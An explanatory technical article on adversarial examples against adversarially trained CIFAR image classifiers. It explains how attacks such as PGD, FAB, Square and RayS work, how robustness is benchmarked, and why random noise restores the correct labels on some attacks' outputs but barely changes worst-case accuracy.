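# Why random noise can undo adversarial examples on adversarially trained image classifiers

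## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a small fixed limit, so that a classifier mislabels it. In image recognition, the change is usually too faint for a person to notice. A person still sees a ship, for example, but the network labels it "truck". The standard remedy is adversarial training, in which the developer generates new adversarial images throughout training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Networks trained this way still mislabel many attacked images. In 2021 Wu and co-authors reported that adding a little random noise to these mislabeled images often restored the right label, and that how often it did so depended on the attack used.

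*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of adversarial examples to two independent discoveries. Biggio and co-authors showed that a small malicious change at test time could make an input evade support vector machines and neural networks. Szegedy and co-authors found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". Random noise of the same size seldom fools a classifier. Adversarial changes take little computation to find, but according to Brau and colleagues, they rarely occur by chance unless they are large.

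### From pixels to a loss

An image classifier of the kind discussed here is a neural network that takes an image x and returns one number for each class. These numbers are the logits, z₁ to z_K for K classes, and the class with the largest logit is the label. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, which people read as probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

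The cross-entropy loss for an image whose true class is y is $L = -\log p_y$. It is close to zero when the true class has nearly all the probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights, written θ, to reduce the average loss over the training images.

If a classifier gives an image of a ship logits of 3 for ship, 2 for truck and 0 for bird, softmax assigns ship a probability of about 71%, and the loss (with natural logarithms) is 0.35. If an attacker alters the image until the ship and truck logits are both 2.5, the loss rises to 0.73 and the image sits on the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the classifier's top two classes tie. If the attacker continues until ship has 2 and truck has 3, the label is wrong and the loss is 1.35. The loss rises smoothly through the boundary and keeps rising beyond it,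 so an attack that only maximises the loss continues after it has already succeeded.

### The budget and the attack

In symbols, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_a} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The ℓ∞ norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε_a is the attack budget. The images within the budget form an "ℓ∞ ball" around x, which is shaped like a cube. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255. A digital image stores each pixel as three brightness values (red, green, blue) between 0 and 255, and the attacker may change each value by at most eight levels, about 3% of the range. For example, a value of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136. Each change is small, but the attacker may change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image at once, in a coordinated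 pattern.

A robustness test is meaningful only if the attacker's budget is small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may shift every pixel value by more than half the range can turn any image into uniform grey, which no classifier could label.

Attackers can only approximate the solution for a network of realistic size, and most of them do it by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The gradient gives, for each of the 3,072 values, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) reads the gradient once and moves every value by the full budget in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack on which most of this field rests, takes smaller steps and reads the gradient again after each:

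$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the ball. (The attack increases the loss, so "ascent" would be more accurate; "descent" refers to minimizing the negative loss.) In practice the attack runs as follows.

1. Start at a random point in the ball, by adding to each pixel value a random amount within the budget.
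2. Run the network on this image, compute the loss, and compute its gradient with respect to every pixel value.
3. Discard the size of each gradient entry, keep its sign, and move the pixel value by α in that direction.
4. Clip any value that is now more than ε_a from the original back to the limit, and any value outside 0 to 255 back into that range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and return the final image.

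On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of eight levels and steps of two levels, with seven steps during training and twenty in their hardest test. Four steps are enough to move a value from its original level to the edge of the budget, so the remaining steps can revise earlier changes.

Whether PGD gets near the true maximum is an empirical matter, and Mądry and colleagues examined it by brute force. For each of several test images they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball and ran it until the loss levelled off. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. The end points themselves were quite distinct, about as far from each other as random points in the ball, so the ball seems to hold many separate peaks of similar height. On the straight line between two peaks the loss sagged in the middle, but it stayed considerably higher than at a random point in the ball.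 Random noise around the original image is thus fairly harmless compared with PGD. (Noise around an image that PGD has already moved is a different experiment.)

They conjectured from the clustering that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that uses only gradients. Many searches found nothing better, which is decent evidence but not a proof.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial training places the attacker's problem inside the developer's:

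$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_a} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. For each batch, the developer runs PGD against the current network, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the resulting images. The next batch needs new attacks because the network has changed. Zhang, Xing and colleagues, whose own method is discussed below, estimate that adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

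Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, justifies the update by showing that the gradient at an exact solution of the inner problem is a descent direction for the whole problem. Its conditions do not strictly hold here, because common network components are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues concede both points and rely on their observation that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training. Brau and colleagues add that, because the inner search may miss the worst image, training minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss and does not guarantee that the finished network is robust.

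The attack used in adversarial training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at a large budget, the network fitted the narrow set of images that a one-step attack produces and had no resistance to PGD. Training with PGD worked much better. Their wide CIFAR-10 network then labelled 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly, down from 95.2% with ordinary training, but it was 56.1% accurate under FGSM and 45.8% accurate under twenty-step PGD. They called the robustness significant "but still far from satisfactory", which seems fair, since PGD lowered the network's accuracy by more than 41 percentage points.

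*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) proposed a variant of adversarial training called TRADES. It trains on the loss for the unmodified image plus a penalty for the largest difference an attacker can create between the network's outputs on that image and on a perturbed copy. The attack used during training therefore never uses the true label. A weight on the penalty sets how much ordinary accuracy the developer gives up for robustness. On a small CIFAR-10 network, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under PGD from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced accuracy on unmodified images from 91.3% to 81.7%.

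### What the attacker can see

PGD is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients. In a score-based black-box attack, the attacker can submit images and read the resulting logits or probabilities but has no gradients, so they try changes and keep those that lower the true class's score. In a label-only attack, the attacker sees only the predicted label, so they can't tell whether they are making progress until it changes. Models in the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge returned only labels, and the organisers ranked each defence by the smallest perturbation that fooled it. A TRADES entry won out of roughly 2,000 submissions.

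An attacker without access to the target network can also compute adversarial examples on another network and hope that they transfer. Seven-step PGD with full access reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 50.0%. Accuracy was 64.2% when the same attack was computed on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when it was computed on an ordinarily trained version of the network. Attacks that use less information are usually weaker, but the exceptions are useful for testing.

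### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

Brau and colleagues formally define robust accuracy, in the strict sense, as the probability that the classifier labels an image correctly and would keep that label under every change within the budget. Zhang and colleagues split its complement, robust error, between images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack and images that it gets right but that lie within the budget of the decision boundary.

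Nobody can compute this quantity exactly for a large network. Complete verification, which either proves that no permitted change alters the label or produces one that does, is NP-complete for common network types. What papers report as robust accuracy is the share of test images still labelled correctly after a given attack. The logic here is one-sided. An attack that finds a mislabelled image has settled the matter for that image, whereas an attack that finds none may just have searched badly. The reported share is therefore an upper bound on the true one. (Certified accuracy, which counts only images with a mathematical proof of stability, bounds it from below.)

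The bound can be very loose. The table shows results for one TRADES network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031 (about 7.9/255). Zhang and colleagues measured every result except the last row, which comes from RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, a public leaderboard.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.92% |
| L-BFGS | 81.58% |
| C&W | 81.24% |
| DeepFool | 61.38% |
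| MI-FGSM | 57.95% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 56.61% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 56.43% |
| AutoAttack | 53.08% |

Someone who had tried only the C&W (Carlini and Wagner) attack might have concluded that the network was almost immune. The loss used in that attack does not fully explain the result, since Mądry and colleagues maximised Carlini and Wagner's loss with PGD on their own network and got 46.8% accuracy, one point from the ordinary PGD figure. The table also shows that when one attack stops improving, this is poor evidence that no better attack exists. Between the two PGD rows, an extra 980 steps lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 points, which looks like convergence, but a different set of attacks lowered it by another three points.

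Defences that did not use adversarial training have done worse. Zhang and colleagues list five CIFAR-10 defences that relied on gradient masking, which makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Attacks designed to get round the masking cut their accuracy to between 0% and 15%.

AutoAttack is meant to measure robustness without depending on the attacker's skill or tuning. It is a fixed ensemble of four attacks with no parameters to set, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all of them. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) lists them as two variants of APGD (a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size), a targeted version of FAB, and Square. Square is score-based and needs no gradients, so it can succeed when misleading gradients cause the other three to fail. On the networks in that paper, FAB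 and Square found nothing that APGD had missed, as expected if there was no gradient masking.

RobustBench fixes the dataset, the perturbation budget and the attack, so that two entries differ only in the model. A fixed attack cannot adapt to an unusual defence, so the organisers restrict which models they admit. They accept that attacks tailored to each defence are valuable, but consider them too slow and impossible to standardise.

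In a copy of the leaderboard from late 2020, just before the noise effect became known, the best CIFAR-10 entry had 65.87% accuracy under attack at 8/255, and the network of Mądry and colleagues had 44.04%. Four published defences scored less than 2%. An ordinarily trained network scored 94.78% on unmodified images but 0.00% under attack.

Scores have risen since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the leading entries as of July 2026. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the leading model correctly labels 93.6% of unmodified images and 75.28% after AutoAttack. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs usually tested at 4/255, the figures are 78.80% and 62.12%. Both leading models use *MeanSparse* (Amini et al., 2024), which reduces the variation of a trained network's internal features around their mean. The previous records after AutoAttack were 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 59.56% on ImageNet. Bunzel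 found no entry more recent than 2024.

The 2021 networks are therefore some way behind today's best, which affects how much accuracy could be recovered by adding noise. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of the TRADES network in the table by about 32 points, compared with about 18 for the current CIFAR-10 leader.

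## What a fragile misclassification is and how often it occurs

Suppose an attack has already pushed an image x′ to a wrong label. Someone now adds to each of its pixel values an independent random amount between −ε_d and ε_d, where ε_d is the defensive radius, and runs the classifier again. The fragility of the misclassification is the probability that the true label comes back:

$$\phi(x') = \Pr_{u}\Big[\arg\max_k z_k(x'+u) = y\Big], \qquad u_i \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon_d, \varepsilon_d)$$

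As before, y is the true class and the z_k are the logits. If the attack changed the predicted label from ship to truck, the noise has to change it back to ship, so a change from truck to bird does not count. A misclassification is fragile when φ is substantial, though there is no standard cut-off. The published measurements don't need one because they are averages over thousands of images. For a single image, anyone who can run the classifier can estimate φ by drawing noise repeatedly, and a hundred draws give a standard error of at most five percentage points.

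An older measure is closely related. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) defines the "destruction rate" of a transformation T, which might be printing an adversarial image and photographing the print:

$$d = \frac{\#\{\text{right when clean, wrong after the attack, right after } T\}}{\#\{\text{right when clean, wrong after the attack}\}}$$

If T is a single draw of noise, d estimates the average of φ over the images whose labels the attack changed. The denominator leaves out images the classifier got wrong before the attack. Later papers did not always exclude these images.

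### Why noise with the attack's radius still counts as small

In the main experiments the noise radius ε_d is 8/255, the same as the attack budget, so the noisy image can differ from the original by up to sixteen levels in each pixel value. But the noise affects the logits much less than an attack of the same radius.

A linear classifier shows how much weaker. Let g be the true class's logit minus its strongest rival's, so that the label is right when g is positive, and suppose a change δ to the image changes g by w·δ for some fixed weights w. An attacker moves every pixel value by the full ε in the harmful direction, and g falls by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Under uniform noise of radius ε the contributions mostly cancel, and the change in g has a standard deviation of only ε‖w‖₂/√3, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squared weights. The ratio of the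 two is

$$\frac{\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\varepsilon\|w\|_2/\sqrt{3}} = \sqrt{3}\,\frac{\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}$$

With n weights of equal size, this ratio equals √(3n). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the attack would shift g by 96 standard deviations of the noise. Unequal weights reduce the ratio, which would be only √3 if g depended on a single pixel value.

In the earlier example with the ship and the truck, the attacker moved g from +1 to −1. If that used the whole budget against an equal-weights classifier, noise of the same radius would move g by about 0.02 in either direction, too little to bring the image back across the boundary from −1. If the attack had stopped at −0.02, the noise would restore the ship label in about 17% of draws. If the image lay exactly on the boundary, it would do so in half of them. Attacks differ in how far past the boundary they stop, which is the first possible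 explanation for the results below.

*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) proves for a family of simple models that, with high probability, the model classifies a point correctly, a small adversarial change makes it misclassify the point, and random changes do not. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, training on images with random noise, even large noise, did little to reduce susceptibility to attacks and substantially lowered accuracy.

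Accuracy on noisy clean images is therefore a separate quantity from fragility, and a poor guide to robustness. For sixteen of the adversarially trained networks discussed below, adding uniform noise of 8/255 to unattacked images changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, but AutoAttack reduced accuracy to anywhere from 42% to 63%. However, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial examples and mistakes on randomly corrupted images come from the same underlying phenomenon, and that progress on one should go with progress on the other. The linear example fits this view, since an image further from the boundary is safer from both noise and attack.

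Fragility also differs from robustness, because it describes only the surroundings of the one mislabelled point that an attack returned. Even if that point is fragile, the classifier is not robust at the original image, and the ball around that image may contain other points that stay mislabelled when noise is added.

### The measurements of 2021

Wu and co-authors tested 25 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, 24 from RobustBench and one they trained themselves with the basic method of Mądry and colleagues. They attacked each network at a budget of 8/255 with nine static attacks, which are computed against the bare network. They then classified the attacked images in three conditions: unchanged, with uniform noise added, and with a perturbation computed to restore the right label. The last is their proposed defence, which a later section covers.

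Four of the nine attacks follow the gradient of a loss within the budget: PGD with twenty steps, a C&W attack that maximises the gap between the strongest false logit and the true one, and two APGD variants from AutoAttack. Of these variants, APGD-CE uses the cross-entropy loss and APGD-T targets one false class after another. DeepFool and FAB search for a small change that just crosses the decision boundary. Square uses only the classifier's output scores, and RayS uses only its predicted label. The ninth attack is the full AutoAttack, which overlaps with four of the others.

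This table and the earlier table of attacks use the same TRADES network, which has a clean accuracy of 84.92%. The C&W attack here has a similar objective to the one in the earlier table, but it is a different and much stronger procedure.

| Attack | Accuracy after attack | Accuracy after attack and noise | Recovered share | Recovered share on 16 other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 55.83% | 56.03% | 1% | 0 to 2% |
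| AutoAttack | 53.09% | 54.51% | 4% | 3 to 7% |
| C&W | 54.47% | 58.65% | 14% | 13 to 17% |
| DeepFool | 58.15% | 65.48% | 27% | 20 to 45% |
| Square | 59.45% | 67.79% | 33% | 31 to 38% |
| RayS | 59.69% | 71.29% | 46% | 39 to 50% |
| FAB | 53.56% | 69.33% | 50% | 46 to 60% |
| Worst of all nine | 53.06% | 53.02% | 0% | −1 to 3% |

Wu and co-authors published the accuracies. The recovered shares are arithmetic on them:

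$$R = \frac{A_{\text{attack+noise}} - A_{\text{attack}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{attack}}}$$

For FAB this is (69.33 − 53.56)/(84.92 − 53.56), or 15.77 points regained out of 31.36 lost. On a test set of 10,000 images, FAB reduced the number of correctly classified images by 3,136, and adding noise then raised it by 1,577. PGD reduced the number by about 2,900, and adding noise raised it by 20.

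The gain of twenty images may be due to chance. Wu and co-authors ran the TRADES evaluation three times and report a variance of 0.04 for the noisy PGD result. If they mean variance in the strict sense, the standard deviation is 0.2 points, as large as the gain. The gains for the other attacks are far larger than 0.2 points.

The last column covers the networks that Wu and co-authors evaluated only once. They list seventeen, but the rows for Gowal and Cui are identical to the second decimal place in every entry. One is presumably a copying error, so the column counts them once. The networks come from different training methods, and their accuracy under AutoAttack varies by more than twenty points. Yet the recovered share for most attacks stays within a fairly narrow range, so the attack predicts it much better than the network does. The exception is DeepFool, whose share more than doubles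 from the lowest network to the highest. The table omits the two APGD variants, whose shares of 2 to 5% and 3 to 6% are close to AutoAttack's.

FAB's share exceeds 50% on eleven of the sixteen networks. A flat boundary should keep it below 50%, because uniform noise is equally likely to push an image in either direction, so a point on the wrong side returns in less than half of draws. Images that the network misclassified before the attack are unlikely to explain the excess, because noise hardly changes accuracy on clean images. The logits around many of these points must favour the true class in a way that a flat boundary cannot reproduce.

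The averages don't show how fragility varies between images. A recovered share of 50% could mean that every image returns to its correct class in half of the noise draws, or that half the images always return and the rest never do. Accuracies alone can't distinguish these cases, but estimating φ for each image over many draws would.

### Gains, losses and what the attacks return

The recovered share is an imperfect measure of average fragility because it subtracts the correct classifications that noise spoils from the misclassifications that noise corrects. PGD moves even the images it fails to get misclassified, leaving some of them close to the decision boundary, and noise will push a few of these across. A recovered share near zero could therefore mean that noise rarely corrects PGD's examples, or that it corrects and spoils roughly equal numbers of classifications.

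Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that AutoAttack by default returns the original image when the attack fails or the network was already wrong. On the TRADES network, it changed the predicted labels of about 32% of the test images, so the other 68% of its output would be clean photographs. These networks lose almost no accuracy when noise is added to clean photographs. The AutoAttack row therefore includes nearly all the rescues but almost none of the losses that PGD's output would show.

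The convention can matter a good deal. Croce and colleagues computed attacks on a TRADES network and tried the resulting images on a version of it with an extra layer. With AutoAttack's output, the modified network appeared to be 60.9% accurate. They then ran APGD on every image to maximise the loss and kept the perturbed result even where it had not fooled the first network. Accuracy fell to 52.2%, below the 53.9% of the unmodified network under AutoAttack. Not all of the 8.7-point drop comes from replacing the clean copies, since AutoAttack also doesn't raise the network's confidence in a wrong label once it has found one. Still, the difference between PGD's 1% and AutoAttack's 4% is not evidence that AutoAttack's successful examples are more fragile, because PGD's row is the more demanding test.

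Another problem is that the "success rates" Wu and co-authors quote for attacks include images that the network mislabelled when clean. In a separate count on the TRADES network, they found that PGD changed the label of 2,908 of the 8,492 initially correct images, or 34%. Subtracting the accuracy after PGD from 100% gives 44% instead, because about 15% of the test set was already misclassified before the attack. Including these images also makes the effect of noise look smaller. After FAB, noise reduces the overall error rate from 46.4% to 30.7%, a fall of about a third, but it removes half of the errors that FAB added.

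### The worst case barely moves

A real attacker can try several methods and use whichever works, so the last row of the table is the relevant one for security. In that row, an image counts as correct only if the network labels it correctly against all nine attacks. Noise barely changed this accuracy on the TRADES network (53.06% before, 53.02% after) or on the strongest network Wu and co-authors tested, a large one by Gowal and co-authors (66.15% before, 66.24% after). Across the sixteen other networks, the change ranged from a loss of 0.14 percentage points to a gain of 1.10, and only one network gained as much as half a point.

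So when noise corrects the classification of an adversarial example from FAB or RayS, one of the other attacks has usually found an adversarial version of the same image that noise does not correct. The large recovered shares describe the particular examples that some attacks return, not a lack of sturdier adversarial examples near those images.

However, the comparison puts the noise at a slight disadvantage. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) points out that running a series of attacks on a classifier with random outputs lowers its measured accuracy by chance alone, because each additional evaluation is another chance for a misclassification. Even a clean image would eventually be misclassified if it were tested often enough. That paper therefore uses the same fixed set of noise vectors for each attack. If Wu and co-authors drew fresh noise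 for each of their nine attacks, an image that keeps its right label in 99% of draws would survive all nine only 91% of the time, and an image that keeps it in half of draws would almost never survive.

The accuracies in the table limit how large this distortion can be. An attacker who has the outputs of all nine attacks on the TRADES network, but must pick one version of each image before the noise is drawn, could always pick AutoAttack's version and keep the network's accuracy down to 54.51%. Even if they knew the noise in advance, they could lower it only to 53.02%. Noise therefore improves accuracy against this attacker by between zero and about 1.5 points. Someone who had tested only with FAB would report an improvement of almost 16 points.

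### CIFAR-100 and a different distance

CIFAR-100 has photographs of the same size as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes. Wu and co-authors tested four networks on it, and the results for two of them closely match the CIFAR-10 pattern. The more accurate of these two labels 69.15% of clean images correctly. Noise raised its accuracy from 37.65% to 54.59% after FAB and from 43.15% to 55.09% after RayS. Its accuracy rose by 0.13 points after PGD and by 0.07 points in the worst case. The recovered shares are 54% for FAB, 46% for RayS and less than 1% for PGD.

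FAB and Square mostly failed on the other two networks, which were trained with TRADES and with basic adversarial training. The basic network was 58.61% accurate on clean images, 52.62% after FAB and 55.11% after Square. That left hardly any damage for noise to repair, so these results don't show that FAB's or Square's examples withstand noise. AutoAttack reduced the basic network's accuracy to 31.70%, but twenty-step PGD, which should be the weaker attack, reduced it to 25.34%. RayS reduced it to 32.31%, and noise then raised it to 58.72%, slightly above the accuracy on clean images. Something probably went wrong with several of the attacks on these two networks. They are also the only networks in the CIFAR-100 set where noise noticeably improved the worst case, by 2.4 points for TRADES and 1.9 for basic training, and those gains are suspect for the same reason.

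Wu and co-authors also tried attacks that limit the ℓ2 norm of the change (its straight-line length) instead of the largest change to any pixel value. At a budget of 0.5 on three CIFAR-10 networks, noise recovered 47% to 52% of the accuracy lost to FAB and 1% to 5% of the accuracy lost to AutoAttack. Worst-case accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point on each network. The pattern does not seem to depend on limiting the largest pixel change.

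### Independent evidence

Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) had already studied how noise can undo an attack in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, mainly on networks without adversarial training. They found that the magnitude of the distortion mattered much more than its kind. Uniform noise, Gaussian noise and image compression recovered similar numbers of labels at similar strengths, so the results of the 2021 tests probably don't depend much on the choice of uniform noise.

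There is much less evidence for adversarially trained networks. *Learning Robust Kernel Ensembles with Kernel Average Pooling* (2022) tests the finding of Wu and co-authors on three CIFAR-10 networks, one of them adversarially trained. The attack was AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 1, twice that of Wu and co-authors, on 1,000 random images. Gaussian noise at test time restored the right label for many of the adversarial examples on all three networks. This supports the existence of the effect, and "many" suggests, if anything, a higher rate than the 1 to 5% above, although the budget and the noise were different. But the experiment used only one attack, so it can't confirm the most striking part of the 2021 results, that recovery depends strongly on the attack.

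Croce and colleagues did not fill this gap. They rebuilt Wu and colleagues' computed defence from its description because they had no access to official code, and they excluded defences that consist only of random noise.

No one appears to have published a repeat of this measurement on networks from 2024 to 2026. The current CIFAR-10 leader loses about 18 points of accuracy to AutoAttack, so if noise still recovered 3 to 7% of that loss, it would restore roughly one point. This estimate is extrapolated from networks of 2020 and earlier, and newer ones could well behave differently.

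## How far past the decision boundary each attack stops

Noise undoes some attacks much more often than others, possibly because the attacks leave the image at different distances past the decision boundary. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) give this as the main reason in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*. The idea is testable because each attack has a known objective and a known stopping rule.

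The relevant distance here is how far an adversarial example lies past the decision boundary, which is separate from how much the attack changed the original image. An attack can make the largest change it is allowed and still stop just past the boundary, if the boundary lies close to that limit.

### Attacks that search for the smallest change

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define an adversarial perturbation as the smallest change that alters the label. Their attack treats the network as linear around the current image. For each false class k it computes the logit gap $f'_k = z_k - z_y$ and the gradient of that gap, $w'_k$. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the nearest boundary is the one with the smallest ratio $|f'_k| / \|w'_k\|_1$, and the attack steps to it by moving every pixel value by that ratio:

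$$r = \frac{|f'_k|}{\|w'_k\|_1}\,\mathrm{sign}(w'_k)$$

Real networks aren't linear, so DeepFool repeats the step from each new image until the label changes. The steps often converge to a point on the boundary, so DeepFool multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 to cross it.

The fast adaptive boundary (FAB) attack has the same aim as DeepFool but does more to keep the result close to the original image. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, point out that nothing in DeepFool's steps does this.

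1. Approximate the nearest boundary by a plane, as DeepFool does.
2. Project both the current image and the original onto that plane, and move to a weighted average of the two projections, with a slight extra push to get across.
3. If the label is now wrong, record the image if it is the closest to the original so far, then go a tenth of the way back towards the original and continue from there.
4. After the last iteration, take the best image found and search for the boundary on the straight line between it and the original.

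FAB's final search matters most for fragility. Suppose "ship" leads "truck" by 1 at the original image, and "truck" leads by 0.25 at the best adversarial image. If the logits changed linearly along the line between the two images, the boundary would be 20% of the way back to the original (0.25/1.25), so FAB tries that point. It does this three times, each time updating one end of the interval. The result is very close to the boundary by design, because FAB is meant to measure the distance to it. One run then gives the robust accuracy at every budget, because an image counts as robust at any budget smaller than the change FAB needed.

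### Attacks that stop after a successful query

Square and RayS have no access to gradients, so they must query the network repeatedly. Wu and colleagues report roughly 1,000 to 40,000 queries per image. On one graphics card, PGD took a few seconds to attack the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, while Square and RayS could take 20 to 30 hours. This long running time is a strong practical reason to stop at the first success.

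*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) minimises the gap between the true class's logit and the largest logit of any other class. The attack first covers the image with vertical stripes, each of which raises or lowers the colour values by the full budget of eight levels. It then repeatedly picks a random square, shifts the colours inside it to either end of the permitted range, and keeps the change if the gap shrinks. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. The attack stops as soon as the label is wrong. By then almost every pixel value has moved by the full budget, so Square's examples are about as far from the original as the budget allows, even when they are barely past the boundary.

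How far Square Attack moves an image past the decision boundary depends on the last square it adds. A large square early in the search can move the image well past the boundary, while a small one late in the search leaves it much closer. Some images are presumably misclassified with the initial stripes alone.

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) describes an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels. It searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is nearest, considering only directions that move every pixel value up or down by the same amount. At each step, the attack flips the sign of the change for a block of pixels and checks whether the image is still misclassified at the best radius found so far. If not, the new direction can't be an improvement, and the attack rejects it after one query. Otherwise, a binary search finds the radius at which the label changes along the new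 direction. The attack counts as successful if the final radius is within the budget.

Wu and colleagues attribute the fragility of both attacks to early stopping, since the image one query earlier did not yet fool the classifier. That explanation fits Square, but for RayS the binary search seems more important. The search ends within a small tolerance of the boundary whether or not the attack keeps looking for a better direction, so stopping early affects the size of the perturbation far more than the distance past the boundary.

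### Attacks that keep raising a loss

PGD does not stop when the label changes. Wu and colleagues ran it for a fixed 20 steps of four brightness levels each. APGD also continues after the label changes. It keeps the image with the highest loss so far. At set checkpoints, if too few recent steps have raised the loss, it halves the step size and resumes from that image. APGD-T uses a loss based on differences between logits.

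In symbols, the objective of the Carlini-Wagner attack, in the form Wu and colleagues used, is:

$$\max_{x' \in B(x,\varepsilon_a)} \Big(\max_{i \ne y} z_i(x') - z_y(x')\Big)$$

This is Square's objective with the sign reversed. The only difference in principle is that Carlini-Wagner keeps increasing the lead after it becomes positive.

AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), includes FAB and Square, two of the attacks whose examples are most fragile. The standard implementation runs its four attacks in sequence, starting with APGD-CE, and each later attack receives only the images on which the earlier ones failed. On the TRADES network, AutoAttack changed about 3,180 correct labels. APGD-CE changed about 2,980 of them, and APGD-T changed nearly all the rest. On fifteen of the sixteen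 other networks, accuracy under APGD-T is within 0.06 points of accuracy under AutoAttack, and on the sixteenth it is within 0.3 points. FAB and Square therefore contribute almost nothing to AutoAttack's output, which explains why noise recovers so few of the labels it changed.

So the four attacks with the highest recovered shares (FAB, RayS, Square and DeepFool) are the four that stop at or near the boundary. This supports the distance explanation only weakly, because it is a ranking of a few attacks, but geometry provides a more demanding test.

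### Noise near a flat boundary

Wu and colleagues don't calculate how close to the boundary an adversarial example must be for noise to undo it. The calculation below is not a published result, but it follows directly from the kind of noise they used. It assumes that the boundary is flat over the distances involved, that only two classes matter, and that no pixel value reaches either end of the 0 to 255 range when the defender adds noise. Distances are straight-line (ℓ2) distances, with pixel values rescaled to the range 0 to 1.

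Let n be the direction perpendicular to the boundary, scaled to length one. Noise u moves the image towards or away from the boundary by n·u. The linear example earlier gave the standard deviation of such a movement as ε‖w‖₂/√3, and because n has length one, this becomes

$$\mathrm{sd}(n \cdot u) = \frac{\varepsilon_d}{\sqrt{3}} = \frac{8/255}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.018$$

This holds for any number of pixels and any orientation of the boundary. The full noise vector is much longer. With 3,072 pixel values, its typical length is about 0.018 × √3072, or 1.0, and nearly all of it is parallel to the boundary.

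An attacker with the same radius can move the image towards the boundary by up to (8/255) × √3072, or about 1.74, if all entries of n have the same size.

As long as no handful of pixels dominates n, the displacement n·u is close to normally distributed. An image at distance d past the boundary then returns with probability

$$\Pr(\text{return}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{0.018}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The last column converts d into brightness levels, for a boundary to which all pixels contribute equally.

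| Distance past the boundary | Chance that noise restores the label | Equivalent change to every pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 levels |
| 0.005 | 39% | 0.02 levels |
| 0.01 | 29% | 0.05 levels |
| 0.02 | 13% | 0.09 levels |
| 0.03 | 5% | 0.14 levels |
| 0.05 | 0.3% | 0.23 levels |

The attacker can change each pixel by up to eight levels. Under these assumptions, the noise almost never undoes an attack that goes a quarter of a level past the boundary, so the fragile region is extremely thin. An attack would often end there only if it aimed for that region or stopped on reaching it.

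*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* describes the same two situations in general terms. In the first, a point lies at a fixed distance from a flat boundary, and the chance that random noise from a ball of fixed radius carries it across shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. In the second, the typical distance to the boundary shrinks towards zero, and the chance of crossing stays above a constant regardless of the number of dimensions. The paper is about clean images, which normally have some margin and so fit the first case. FAB's examples fit the second because FAB removes the margin on the far side of the boundary.

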